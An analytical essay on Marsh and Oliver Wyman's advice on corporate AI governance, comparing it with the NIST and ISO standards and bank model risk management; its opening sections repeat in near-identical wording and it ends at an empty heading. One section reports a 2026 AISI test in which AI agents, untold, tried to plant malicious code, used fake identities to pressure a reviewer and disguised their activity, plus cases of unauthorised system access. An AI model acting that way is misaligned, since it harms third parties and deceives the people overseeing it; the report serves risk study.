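# Marsh McLennan and Oliver Wyman on how companies should govern AI

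## The firm and its 2020 framework for AI governance

Marsh is a New York insurance broking and consulting group that traded as Marsh McLennan until January 2026. Since 2020 it has published advice on AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks a company uses to decide which AI it uses and who answers for the results. The advice is mainly for businesses that use AI, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a retailer that sorts job applications, rather than for the laboratories that develop it. The group sells much of what it recommends, which is a reason to compare its advice with the law and with evidence from others.

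### The group and its interest in AI risk

The group has four businesses. Marsh Risk, the insurance broker long known as Marsh, advises organisations on their risks and finds insurers to cover them. Guy Carpenter arranges reinsurance, the insurance that insurers themselves buy. Mercer advises employers on health benefits, pensions and pay. Oliver Wyman is a management consultancy whose AI governance work focuses on banks and other financial firms. The group's *Annual Report 2025* puts its revenue at $27 billion, of which the broker earned about 54%, Mercer 23% and Guy Carpenter 10%. The remaining 13% came from Marsh Management Consulting, which includes Oliver Wyman, a branding consultancy and an economics consultancy.

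The group's name varies across its documents because each uses the name current at the time. The 2020 paper appeared under "Marsh & McLennan Companies", which the group shortened to Marsh McLennan in April 2021, according to Consulting.us' *Marsh McLennan to rebrand to Marsh* (2025). Marsh McLennan (2025) announced on 14 October of that year that it would become Marsh, and the change took effect on 14 January 2026. Its four businesses will rebrand by 2027. Guy Carpenter will become Marsh Re and Mercer will become Marsh People and Investments, while Oliver Wyman will keep its name and add "a Marsh business".

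The firm earns most of its money from broking. When a client buys a policy through Marsh Risk, the broker takes a commission or a fee. Insurers also pay it separately, and in parts of the business those payments depend on how much insurance it places with them or how profitable the policies are. Oliver Wyman mostly charges its clients directly. Marsh's *Generative AI Services* shows how the firm combines advice and broking for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. A client can start with briefing sessions, then get an analysis of scenarios specific to its business and a liability assessment with a risk scorecard. The client can then insure the remaining risk, and the firm that measured the risk and advised on reducing it earns a commission on that insurance.

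Oliver Wyman also makes money from the spread of AI. Its AI team, Quotient, is its fastest-growing practice, according to the group's chief executive, John Doyle (Carrier Management, 2026). In August 2026 the consultancy joined a partner programme run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for firms that help companies deploy them. In the same announcement, Oliver Wyman (2026) said it had advised on more than $50 billion of AI-related capital deployment. In November it agreed to buy Synpulse, a technology consultancy for banks, insurers and wealth managers. The deal is expected to close in early 2027 (Cueto, 2026, *Marsh’s Oliver Wyman to buy Synpulse in AI consulting push*).

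This gives the firm a reason to describe AI risk as serious enough that clients need help, but manageable enough that they should still go ahead. The 2020 paper takes roughly that position, though the firm's incentive doesn't make the advice wrong.

### Some vocabulary

An AI inventory is a maintained list of all the AI a company uses. It should include AI inside bought software, which is easy to overlook. If a retailer buys a tool to rank job applicants, for example, the inventory entry would list the tool's owner (perhaps the head of recruitment), its purpose, the data that goes into it and how much depends on the tool.

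The risk register is a separate list of things that could go wrong. One entry might be "ranks women below equally qualified men". The entry identifies the ranking tool as the source of the risk and includes an estimate of the damage, the controls, and the monitoring. A control is any measure that makes the failure less likely or less harmful, such as a monthly comparison of selection rates for men and women, or a rule that a recruiter reads a sample of the rejected applications. If a company's inventory is incomplete, its register will be too, because it can't record the risks of systems it doesn't know it has.

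### What the 2020 paper warns against

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2020 paper by Hoster, Riddell and Smith-Bingham, sets out a governance framework for companies. All three worked at Marsh & McLennan Advantage, a unit of the group. The pandemic was pushing businesses to automate quickly, and they worried that this was happening without safeguards.

The 2020 framework sorts AI risks into near-term financial ones and lasting reputational ones. On the financial side, poor governance wastes investment, and a company that cannot explain a bad outcome from a "black box" system loses its customers' trust and then their business. Attackers can also destabilise a system by tampering with its inputs or code. On the reputational side, a company may misuse personal data for profit. Narrow training data and homogeneous development teams may lead to biased outputs, as with the recruiting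 tool that Amazon scrapped because it disadvantaged women. Automation may also eliminate jobs and turn the public against the company.

Hoster and colleagues say a company's existing IT governance would not catch these problems because it is good at getting a system delivered but poor at foreseeing what a self-learning system will do afterwards. Simple rules and inputs can produce outputs that are hard to predict. The model can also drift, meaning its performance changes after launch, often because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. If other parts of the business rely on its outputs, an error can compound before anyone notices.

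This account of the mechanism is sensible, but it is odd to list bias among the reputational risks. A hiring tool that disadvantages women can break discrimination law from its first day of use, and a lawsuit is a financial loss. Harm is also classified mostly from the company's point of view, with the rejected applicant treated as a source of bad publicity.

### The review of published frameworks

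To decide what a framework should contain, the authors reviewed what they describe as "more than 60" published frameworks. Their exhibit shows 59, with 7 from Big Tech, 7 from companies adopting AI, 9 from think tanks, 7 from academics, 17 from governments and 12 from multistakeholder organisations. The discrepancy is minor. A bigger problem is that the paper neither lists the frameworks nor explains how the authors chose and scored them, so nobody else can repeat the review.

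Its main finding is that the 14 company frameworks favour voluntary good practice over regulation and cover accountability and intent less than transparency and security. Hoster and colleagues call this an "instinctive reticence" that could expose companies to a backlash from consumers and regulators when something goes wrong. One plausible reason, which is my guess and not the paper's, is that companies can treat transparency and security as engineering work, whereas accountability invites outside scrutiny and intent raises the question of whether to build a system at all.

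## The firm and its 2020 framework for AI governance

Marsh is a New York insurance broking and consulting group that traded as Marsh McLennan until January 2026. Since 2020 it has published advice on AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks that determine which AI a company uses and who answers for the results. The advice is mainly for businesses that use AI, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a retailer that sorts job applications, rather than the laboratories that develop it. The group also sells much of what it recommends, which is a reason to compare its advice with the law and evidence from other sources.

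### The group and its interest in AI risk

The group has four businesses. Marsh Risk, the insurance broker long known as Marsh, advises organisations on their risks and finds insurers to cover them. Guy Carpenter arranges reinsurance, the insurance that insurers buy. Mercer advises employers on health benefits, pensions and pay. Oliver Wyman is a management consultancy whose AI governance work centres on banks and other financial firms. Marsh's *Annual Report 2025* puts the group's revenue at $27 billion, of which Marsh Risk earned about 54%, Mercer 23% and Guy Carpenter 10%. The remaining 13% came from Marsh Management Consulting, the unit that contains Oliver Wyman and two other consultancies, one in branding and one in economics.

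The group's name varies between documents because each uses the name current at the time. The 2020 paper appeared under "Marsh & McLennan Companies", which the group shortened to Marsh McLennan in April 2021, according to Consulting.us' *Marsh McLennan to rebrand to Marsh* (2025). Marsh McLennan (2025) announced the change to Marsh on 14 October 2025, and it took effect on 14 January 2026. The group's four businesses will rebrand by 2027. Guy Carpenter will become Marsh Re and Mercer will become Marsh People and Investments, while Oliver Wyman will keep its name and add "a Marsh business".

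Most of the firm's money comes from broking. When a client buys a policy through Marsh Risk, the broker takes a commission or a fee. Insurers also pay it separately, and in parts of the business those payments depend on how much it places with them or how profitable the policies are. Oliver Wyman mostly charges its clients directly. Marsh's *Generative AI Services* describes how the firm combines advice and broking for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. A client can start with briefing sessions, go on to an analysis of scenarios specific to its business, and receive a liability assessment with a risk scorecard. Insurance then covers risk that remains, so the same firm measures the risk, advises on reducing it and can earn again by arranging the insurance.

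Oliver Wyman also earns money from the spread of AI. John Doyle, the group's chief executive, said that Oliver Wyman's AI team, Quotient, is its fastest-growing practice (Carrier Management, 2026). In August 2026 the consultancy joined Anthropic's partner network for firms that help companies deploy its Claude models. In the same announcement, Oliver Wyman (2026) said it had advised on more than $50 billion of AI-related capital deployment. In November it agreed to buy Synpulse, a technology consultancy for banks, insurers and wealth managers. Cueto (2026), in *Marsh’s Oliver Wyman to buy Synpulse in AI consulting push*, reports that the deal is expected to close in early 2027.

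This gives the firm a reason to describe AI risk as serious enough that clients need help but manageable enough that they should go ahead with AI anyway. The 2020 paper takes roughly that position, though the firm's incentive does not make the advice wrong.

### Some vocabulary

A company's AI inventory is a maintained list of all the AI it uses. If a retailer buys a tool to rank job applicants, the entry would name an owner, such as the head of recruitment, and record the tool's purpose, the data that goes into it and how much depends on the tool. The inventory should also include AI inside bought software, which is easy to overlook.

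The risk register is a list of things that could go wrong. One entry might be "ranks women below equally qualified men", recorded with the ranking tool it applies to, the estimated damage, the controls and the monitoring. A control is any measure that makes the failure less likely or less harmful, such as a monthly comparison of selection rates for men and women, or a rule that a recruiter reads a sample of the rejected applications. If a company's inventory is incomplete, its register will be too, because it can't record the risks of systems it doesn't know it has.

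### What the 2020 paper warns against

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2020 paper by Hoster, Riddell and Smith-Bingham, sets out a governance framework for companies. All three worked at Marsh & McLennan Advantage, a unit of the group. The pandemic was pushing businesses to automate quickly, and the three worried that doing so without safeguards would expose companies to new risks.

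They sort those risks into near-term financial ones and lasting reputational ones. On the financial side, poor governance wastes investment, and a company that cannot explain a bad outcome from a "black box" system loses its customers' trust and then their business. Attackers can also destabilise a system by tampering with its inputs or code. On the reputational side, a company may misuse personal data for profit. Narrow training data and development teams that lack diversity may lead to biased outputs, as with the recruiting tool that Amazon scrapped because it disadvantaged women. Automation may also eliminate jobs and turn the public against the company.

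Hoster and colleagues say that a company's existing IT governance helps to get a system built and delivered, but is poorly suited to foreseeing unexpected harm. Even simple rules and inputs can produce unpredictable outputs once a system learns by itself. The model can also drift, meaning that its performance changes after launch, often because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. If other parts of the business rely on its outputs, an error can compound before anyone notices.

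This is a sensible account of the mechanism, but it is odd to class bias as a reputational risk. A hiring tool that disadvantages women can break discrimination law as soon as a company uses it, and a lawsuit is a financial loss. The classification also covers harm mostly from the company's side, with the rejected applicant included chiefly as a source of bad publicity.

### The review of published frameworks

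To decide what a framework should contain, the three reviewed frameworks that others had published. They give the number as "more than 60" in one place and "60-plus" in another, but their exhibit shows 59: 7 from Big Tech, 7 from companies adopting AI, 9 from think tanks, 7 from academics, 17 from governments and 12 from multistakeholder organisations. This small discrepancy doesn't affect the substance. A bigger problem is that the paper neither lists the frameworks nor explains how the three chose and scored them, so nobody else can repeat the review.

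The main finding is that the 14 company frameworks favour voluntary good practice over regulation and cover accountability and intent less than transparency and security. Hoster and colleagues call this an "instinctive reticence" that could expose companies to a backlash when something goes wrong. They don't explain the reticence, but one plausible reason is that companies can treat transparency and security as engineering work, whereas accountability invites outside scrutiny and intent raises the question of whether to build a system at all.

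Independent research supports part of this. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a study that scored 112 AI ethics documents from 25 countries for 25 ethical concepts. Private-sector documents covered fewer of the concepts, engaged less with law and regulation, and focused more on client-facing issues and technical fixes. This closely matches the finding about regulation, but the match with the finding about accountability and intent is looser because the summary does not report on those two headings. An earlier survey of ethics guidelines, *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), reports a harsher view, that companies use soft policy to recast social problems as technical ones or to avoid regulation altogether.

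### Five dimensions

The framework itself has five dimensions, with twelve imperatives under them.

| Dimension | Imperatives |
|---|---|
| Intent | *Justifiability*: show that design, implementation and decisions match the stated purpose. *Integrity*: use data responsibly and appropriately. |
| Fairness | *Equality*: promote equal access and similar opportunities for all. *Impartiality*: make biased outcomes as rare as possible. |
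| Transparency | *Explainability*: produce diagnostics that developers, practitioners and consumers can interpret, and eliminate "black box" outputs. *Repeatability*: generate predictable and reproducible outputs, with supervision and maintenance. |
| Safety/security | *User privacy*: protect it, and keep the AI's influence to its express purpose. *Threat protection*: guard against intrusion and malicious inputs. *Data governance*: manage data as a whole. |
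| Accountability | *Auditability*: make outputs traceable, so that insiders and outsiders can test them. *Compliance*: obey the law and contribute to the regulatory agenda. *Stakeholder focus and trust*: adopt stakeholder-centred policies with clear enforcement. |

The paper includes accountability and intent as full parts of its framework, so it avoids the omission it finds in other companies' work. It is less successful at avoiding the other habit, since its compliance imperative is for a business to obey the law and, in the same line, to help shape it.

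The table works well as a checklist of topics, but it is a loose standard because most of its imperatives have no threshold. For example, a retailer could check its ranking tool for bias by comparing how many men and women it shortlists, or by comparing how often it wrongly rejects good candidates of each sex. The two checks can give opposite answers, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. On transparency, Hoster and colleagues want explanations that consumers can follow, but they also advise companies to be selective about what they disclose, since a competitor can sometimes reconstruct an algorithm from explanations of its output. They leave each company to find the balance.

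### Seven working parts

The more practical half of the paper describes seven mechanisms for applying the framework. The first is an oversight committee, with a level of ambition that the board of directors endorses. Its members might come from risk management, IT, legal, compliance, audit, human resources and public affairs.

The paper says the committee must be independent of the development team, though it gives little argument for this. Developers want their system to launch, and their managers often judge them by whether it does. They also share the assumptions that went into it, and the paper itself remarks that homogeneous teams can fail to see prejudice in their own product. A committee drawn from other departments has less of both problems. But it may depend on the testing that reaches it, because a lawyer and a public affairs director cannot tell by themselves whether a model works.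 The paper also doesn't explicitly give the committee power to stop a launch. It suggests outside reviewers where public scrutiny is intense and insists that they have enough access and authority to avoid "the perception of a whitewashing", a condition that would make sense for the committee too.

The next part of the framework is a data and systems taxonomy, which is effectively an AI inventory. It records each application, including third-party ones, with its data inputs, patterns of use, sensitivities, required tests and expected outputs. The risk register then links possible failures to these systems and estimates the size of their impact and how vulnerable the company is. Analytics and testing are based on the register and cover bias checks, monitoring for consistency, back testing (running the model on past cases with known outcomes) and thresholds at which a person steps in. The paper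 calls for frequent testing for as long as the system runs, since a model that passed at launch may drift later.

Policies and enforcement cover the whole life of a system, from proposal to retirement. They specify who approves what and who may change it, and performance indicators show whether people comply. Training is mandatory for staff who develop, select or use AI tools. Including those who select tools is sensible, because a purchasing manager can introduce as much risk as a programmer.

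The remaining topic is vendor management. A company that buys its AI should understand the vendor's own controls and contractually require the vendor to be open about deviations. It should not expect the vendor to "bear the brunt of any mishap", because customers first blame whoever is closest to them. An applicant whom the ranking tool rejects unfairly applied to the retailer and has probably never heard of the software company. Legal responsibility is a separate matter. The EU AI Act gives duties to both companies, and a good contract may let the retailer recover its money from the vendor, but that would come later and would not repair the retailer's reputation.

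The firm has also been a buyer of AI. In 2023 it gave its staff LenAI, a generative AI tool that runs on a privately hosted version of OpenAI's models. Oliver Wyman's *Marsh McLennan Develops New Generative AI Tool* (2023) lists compulsory user training, minimal data retention, limits on the data the tool can reach, and an assessment against emerging rules. Risk, legal and compliance teams worked in "close partnership" with the developers, which is useful but is not independent oversight. Early users estimated that the tool saved them eight hours a week, but the announcement gives no figure for how often it is wrong. Because this is a press release, the firm may well have done more than it lists.

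The paper gives no evidence that its framework works. It cites no company that adopted the seven parts and then had fewer failures, and according to its closing disclaimer, the advice is based on the group's experience as brokers and consultants. Most of the parts are ordinary risk management applied to AI. That counts in their favour, but only by analogy with other kinds of risk.

### Generative AI and the demand for transparency

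The paper came out two years before ChatGPT, and its examples are systems for tasks such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Both transparency imperatives are difficult to apply to generative AI.

Repeatability is the simpler case. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes by calculating a probability for every possible next fragment of text and then usually drawing one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. An operator can make the output much more consistent by turning off the random draw, so that the model always picks the most likely fragment. Answers can still vary, because tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic can change the choice between fragments that are almost equally likely, and a vendor may replace the model without the customer's involvement. Even a perfectly reproducible model may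 be unpredictable, because a harmless rewording of the question may change the answer.

Eliminating black boxes is even harder. A simple credit-scoring formula might have a dozen inputs, each with a known weight, so the lender can tell a rejected applicant that existing debts lowered the score the most. A large language model has billions of unlabeled numerical parameters. If someone asks it for reasons, it generates more text, which may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Taken literally, the imperative would have ruled out many image-recognition systems in 2020, and today it would rule out most of the AI that companies are buying.

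The firm has since conceded the point, though without mentioning the 2020 paper. Marsh's undated page *Two years after ChatGPT* describes explainability and repeatable outputs as a common focus for traditional AI but "technically challenging" for generative AI. For generative AI, it says, the effort shifts to human oversight and iterative testing such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

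The concession is right, but more of the 2020 framework still applies than one might expect. A company can still log each prompt, model version, setting and output, which meets much of the auditability imperative. It can also ask the model the same question a hundred times and count the wrong answers, which makes the test statistically repeatable even when the outputs vary.

But the substitutes are weaker than what they replace. Red teaming can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Human oversight works well when the reviewer can check the output against something, such as a summary against the original contract. It works much less well when the reviewer has one afternoon to check a system's ranking of four hundred job applicants. If the applicant ranked last asks why, the retailer cannot get a reliable answer from either method.

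## AI inventories, controls and the NIST and ISO standards

The firm's advice has become shorter and more procedural since 2020. *From regulatory constraint to strategic compass*, a June 2026 Marsh article on the EU AI Act, is aimed largely at human resources departments and reduces AI governance to five steps.

### The five steps

A company starts with an inventory of its AI systems, which records each system's owner, purpose, data sources and criticality (how much depends on it). Marsh wants the inventory to be a "living view", so someone has to keep it current.

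The company then picks out the uses that the EU AI Act probably classes as high-risk and ranks them by their effect on people and customers, their exposure to regulators and how much operations depend on them. Ranking matters because testing costs money. In *5 Critical Factors To Mobilize Generative AI The Right Way*, Agarwal, Sureka and colleagues at Oliver Wyman similarly recommend stricter testing for high-impact models that deal with customers than for low-risk internal assistants, because too many controls "can paralyze innovation". Whether customers see the output is only a rough guide to risk, though, because an internal assistant that can read the payroll and send emails can do more damage than a public chatbot that only gives opening hours.

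For the third step, Marsh lists eight minimum controls: transparency, data quality, bias testing, human oversight, logging, incident handling, change management and third-party assurance. Change management means testing and approving an update before it goes live, and third-party assurance is evidence from a vendor that its product works as promised.

The fourth step is to decide who approves a system, who hears about problems and who can decide what to do about them. The last step is monitoring, with periodic reviews, audits and documents that would satisfy an outsider. Marsh suggests using performance indicators to track whether the system does its job and risk indicators to detect when a failure is becoming more likely.

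The order of the steps is a little odd. The inventory already needs a named owner for every system, but the company doesn't decide who has authority until step four. Staff who followed the steps literally would rank risks before anyone had the power to accept or refuse them, so it makes more sense to rank risks and assign authority together.

The rest of the list is conventional. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework with similar parts. KPMG (2026), which competes for this kind of work, also pairs risks with controls in a guide built around the EU law and the two standards discussed below. Marsh's article has no thresholds or testing schedules, and it ends with a list of services that would provide these details.

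### AI inside bought software

The "embedded AI features" that Marsh wants in the inventory are easy to miss because companies usually learn about software when they buy it. If a vendor adds a ranking feature to a recruitment program that the company licensed years ago, there is no new purchase to prompt a review, and a recruiter using the program may be the first to notice. The feature may also send applicants' data to a model run by another company with which the employer has no contract.

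Marsh's undated article *Debunking Generative AI myth #2* starts with an inventory of "all models" and their broad uses. But a buyer often can't tell which model is inside a product, and one model may both draft birthday messages and summarise medical records. The June 2026 version counts systems and uses, which is better.

Marsh doesn't explain how to find hidden AI features. A company could ask every vendor about them at renewal, require vendors by contract to announce new ones, and search expense claims for AI subscriptions. It could also ask its staff what AI tools they use, and they will answer more honestly if they don't expect punishment.

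### Three kinds of control and the question of ownership

Marsh's *Debunking Generative AI myth #1* argues that some companies are wrong to leave AI risk to the chief information security officer, because security technology is only one of three kinds of control. Technical controls include access restrictions and monitoring. Process controls are the policies and approvals that determine who may use which tools, and people controls are mainly training.

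The argument relies on the example of an employee who pastes confidential data into a public chatbot. Marsh says that even robust technical controls will not prevent this. That is right about a personal phone at home but too strong for a company laptop, where software can block the website or the paste. Marsh also argues that a CISO can enforce a rule about, say, the Chinese model DeepSeek only after someone has made the rule, which is a decision for senior management. Many of the possible losses, such as those from defamation, copyright infringement and discrimination, are also outside a CISO's expertise.

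Marsh divides the work of governing AI among several leaders. The board oversees strategy and process controls, the chief information security officer (CISO) or chief technology officer oversees technical controls, and the head of human resources oversees training. Privacy, legal and business leaders also have roles. The risk manager coordinates them all and checks vendors for liability, and the CISO checks the vendors' technology.

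This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who owns the risk. Marsh's *AI in business*, which advises risk managers, warns that spreading responsibility across departments can leave nobody ultimately accountable. It recommends defining ownership by creating a cross-functional team, which could easily reproduce the problem. A team can advise, but one named person should be able to switch a system off. Risk managers often buy their company's insurance, so Marsh is recommending a central role for its own customers.

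Companies disagree about who should own AI risk. Airmic, a UK association for risk and insurance professionals, polled its members in August 2024. *No consensus as to who should own AI risk* (2024) reports that 24% named the chief executive as the primary owner and another 24% named the chief information security officer. Others named the chief technology officer, the chief compliance officer or legal counsel, and one named a transformation director. Airmic gives no sample size, and the poll was a quick weekly one, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Practice may have changed since then. BSI's *AI governance moves from ICT teams to the boardroom* (2026) reports a shift towards the board, although BSI sells certification and so benefits when boards take an interest.

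### An illustration: a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an appliance retailer puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot's entry in the AI inventory lists the head of customer service as its owner and answering questions about orders, returns and products as its purpose. The data sources are the product manuals, the returns policy and customers' order histories. The entry also records that the vendor's software runs on another company's language model. Criticality is medium because staff could take over by phone.

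Marsh's next step in *myth #2* is to write scenarios of what could realistically go wrong, from frequent and minor to rare and severe. The retailer picks one of each kind for its risk register and matches both with controls.

| | Wrong returns terms | Unsafe advice about a product |
|---|---|---|
| Likely pattern | Frequent, about £50 each time | Rare, but could injure someone |
| Technical control | The chatbot quotes the returns page word for word | Safety questions go straight to a person |
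| Process control | The owner approves every change to the model | The owner can switch the chatbot off at once |
| People control | Staff learn to correct and record mistakes | Staff learn which complaints to escalate that day |
| Indicator | Errors in 200 random conversations a week; four prompt an investigation | Failures on 500 safety questions before each change; one blocks the change |

The chatbot handles 40,000 conversations a month and gets the returns terms wrong in one of every 200, which makes 200 errors a month. If a tenth of those customers hold the retailer to what the chatbot told them, the retailer pays about £1,000 a month. The weekly sample should contain one error on average. Four or more would turn up by chance only about once a year, so four is a reasonable threshold for an alarm.

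Random sampling is nearly useless for finding unsafe advice. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, it does so about five times a year, but a reviewer who reads 200 conversations a week would find one roughly every ten years. The retailer therefore needs the targeted test. Even if the chatbot passes all 500 questions, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate on similar questions is below about 0.6%.

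Marsh suggests that risk managers track prediction accuracy, user satisfaction, response times and compliance metrics, and review them monthly or quarterly. User satisfaction and response times would not reveal either failure here. For example, a customer who is wrongly told that he has 60 days to return a kettle would still be satisfied with the answer.

Marsh then has the company compare the possible losses with its insurance, including the limits (the most an insurer will pay) and the retentions (the part the company pays itself). The retailer would absorb a loss of £1,000 a month, but an injury claim could be large enough for insurance to matter. Expressing the risks in money also lets directors compare them with other risks. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) promotes this approach for technology risks generally.

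### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. More than 240 organisations contributed, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 remains current while NIST works on a revision.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and culture, so the retailer would use it to decide who may approve a chatbot. Under Map, the retailer works out what the chatbot is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong, then makes an initial decision about whether to go ahead. Measure covers testing and tracking, such as the weekly sample and the 500 safety questions. Under Manage, the retailer acts on the results to prevent failures and respond to them. A NIST presentation includes insurance among the tools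 for this.

NIST doesn't intend the functions as a checklist, and companies may choose the parts that suit them. Most would start with the govern function and then move to map. One of the more useful provisions of the measure function is that companies should document the risks they cannot or will not measure. The retailer would have to write down that it doesn't know how often its chatbot gives dangerous advice.

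ISO/IEC 42001, first published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines through which an organisation controls its AI. It sets out a repeating cycle. The organisation plans how it will assess risks and which controls it will apply, and it must justify leaving out any control listed in the standard's annex. It then carries out the plan, which includes assessing how its AI systems affect people and society. Finally, it audits itself, senior managers review the results, and the organisation corrects what went wrong.

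The NIST framework and the ISO standard overlap a good deal. NIST has matched its framework to the final draft of the ISO standard, pairing, for example, its provision on how much risk management a system needs with ISO's clauses on risk assessment and treatment. The main difference is that a company can say it follows the NIST framework without anyone verifying it, but to get an ISO certificate, it needs an outside auditor to find that it meets the requirements. The certificate covers the management system and doesn't guarantee any product. In principle, the retailer could pass with a chatbot that often makes mistakes, if it had measured the errors and had a defensible process for accepting them.

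Marsh offers to design and implement management systems that comply with ISO 42001. The firm doesn't appear to have published a detailed application of the NIST framework. Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Risk* (2024) cites NIST, but the work it cites is a separate report on cybersecurity. The following comparison is therefore not the firm's own.

Marsh's inventory and accountability steps belong under NIST's govern function, and its risk classification belongs under map. Its controls fall partly under measure, which includes bias testing, and partly under manage, which includes incident handling. Monitoring falls mostly under measure. NIST also covers some things that the five steps omit, such as retiring a system safely (which the 2020 paper did include) and consulting people outside the company whom the system affects. The five steps also omit the decision about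 whether to use AI at all, although Marsh raises it elsewhere in the same article. Marsh goes further than NIST on estimating losses and matching them to insurance.

### Does generative AI only amplify old risks?

Marsh's *Debunking Generative AI myth #3* claims that generative AI "has not created a completely new class of risk" but amplifies familiar ones. Privacy concerns existed before models trained on vast datasets, misinformation before software could write it, and technology errors before chatbots invented facts. Marsh bases this claim on its "extensive analyses", which it doesn't set out in the article.

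The claim supports Marsh's view that existing insurance policies should keep covering such losses, but it comes with qualifications. Jaymin Kim, who works on emerging technologies at Marsh, was more cautious in the November 2023 slides *Generative AI risks and insurance considerations*, writing that "new risks may arise" as systems develop new capabilities. *Myth #3* also allows for new classes of risk and mentions agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Marsh's *Three key insights on generative AI risks for South African organisations* makes a narrower claim, that there is no entirely new category of "insurable risk" yet.

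Whether this is right depends on what counts as a category. If categories are kinds of harm, such as injury, theft or lost business, almost no technology creates one. But Marsh says the internet created a new class, cyber risk, even though much of cybercrime is theft, fraud and extortion. The internet changed how the harm came about and what companies had to do to prevent it, and generative AI should be judged on whether it does the same.

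The evidence most awkward for Marsh comes from a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge run 122 times with seven models. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyber misuse. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

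In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

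Anthropic has described four similar incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

Marsh could reasonably reply that malicious code and fake identities are old methods, and that old defences stopped them. A human reviewer rejected the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and still recommends standard cyber hygiene as the most effective response. The conditions were also unusual, because the filters were off and some tasks wrongly led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. Marsh had also named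 agentic AI as a possible source of new risks.

But these defences belonged to the target. The company running the agent has a different problem, because its agent may attack a third party without being told to and without a hacker or malicious employee being involved. Ordinary cyber hygiene mostly keeps intruders out, so the operator also needs to restrict what the agent can reach and watch it as it works. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the agent this way. It noticed only because general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

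US agencies have started to treat this as a distinct kind of incident. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a presidential order of September 2026 requires agencies to use instead of "AI", Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. The guidance draws on existing cybersecurity practice but identifies some "novel considerations". It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that deploy them.

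Marsh's claim therefore holds up fairly well for the kinds of loss that appear in an insurance policy and for chatbots that only answer questions, but it is a poor guide to controls for agents. A company that believes it faces only familiar risks may not record what an agent can do without anyone's approval, which is the field an agent's inventory entry most needs. Marsh's June 2026 list has no such field.

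AI can also pose a serious risk by amplifying existing kinds of loss, even if it creates no new ones. *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide from the insurer Chubb, describes AI as making these losses more severe, more uncertain and more correlated, meaning more likely to happen together. If a thousand retailers use chatbots built on the same model, one bad update could affect them all in the same week.

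### Evidence that these programmes reduce losses

The case for the programmes rests mostly on reasoning. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST left evaluation of its framework to future work and encouraged users to check for themselves whether it had helped. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, published by the OECD's AI policy observatory, compares basic AI safeguards with seatbelts and smoke detectors. The comparison is plausible, but decades of accident and fire records support those devices, and no similar records exist yet for AI inventories. Marsh acknowledges that loss data are limited and has elsewhere reported few claims specific to generative AI.

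Such evidence would be hard to produce even with more claims. Well-run companies are more likely to adopt a governance programme and would probably have fewer losses anyway. A careful inventory may also make a company look worse at first, because the company starts to notice failures it used to miss. A fair study would compare similar companies over several years and count their losses the same way.

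Marsh is better placed than most to check whether companies with better control scores later have fewer or smaller claims, because it both scores clients' controls and arranges their insurance. It would need the clients' permission, but even a modest result would be more useful to a buyer than another list of controls.

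## Model risk management for AI in banks

Banks were testing models long before they had chatbots, because a bank can lose a lot of money on a bad credit model before anyone notices. This testing grew into model risk management (MRM), in which a bank lists its models, tests them and has people who did not build them challenge the results. Much of Oliver Wyman's work on AI governance extends this practice to AI.

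### Models, validation and risk tiers

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2 and issued jointly with two other US agencies, defines a model narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition covers a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default from her income and debts, but not a spreadsheet that adds up last month's loans. Model risk is the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Even an accurate model can carry this risk, for example if a bank uses its mortgage model to approve credit cards.

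Validation is independent testing of whether a model works for its intended use. Validators examine the design, assumptions and data, compare the model's estimates with what later happened, and keep monitoring it after launch. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 20 should default, and 60 defaults would need explaining. The US guidance calls for validators with expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The firm's 2020 framework gave its oversight committee independence but no explicit power to get models changed.

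Banks can't test every model equally hard, so they sort them into risk tiers. The US agencies consider a model's complexity and its "materiality", which combines its purpose with how much depends on its output. A model that estimates losses on a £5 billion mortgage book would go in the top tier and get a full validation. For a model that predicts queues in branches, the bank might only record that it exists and check occasionally that nobody has started using it for something more important.

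### Why generative AI is hard to validate

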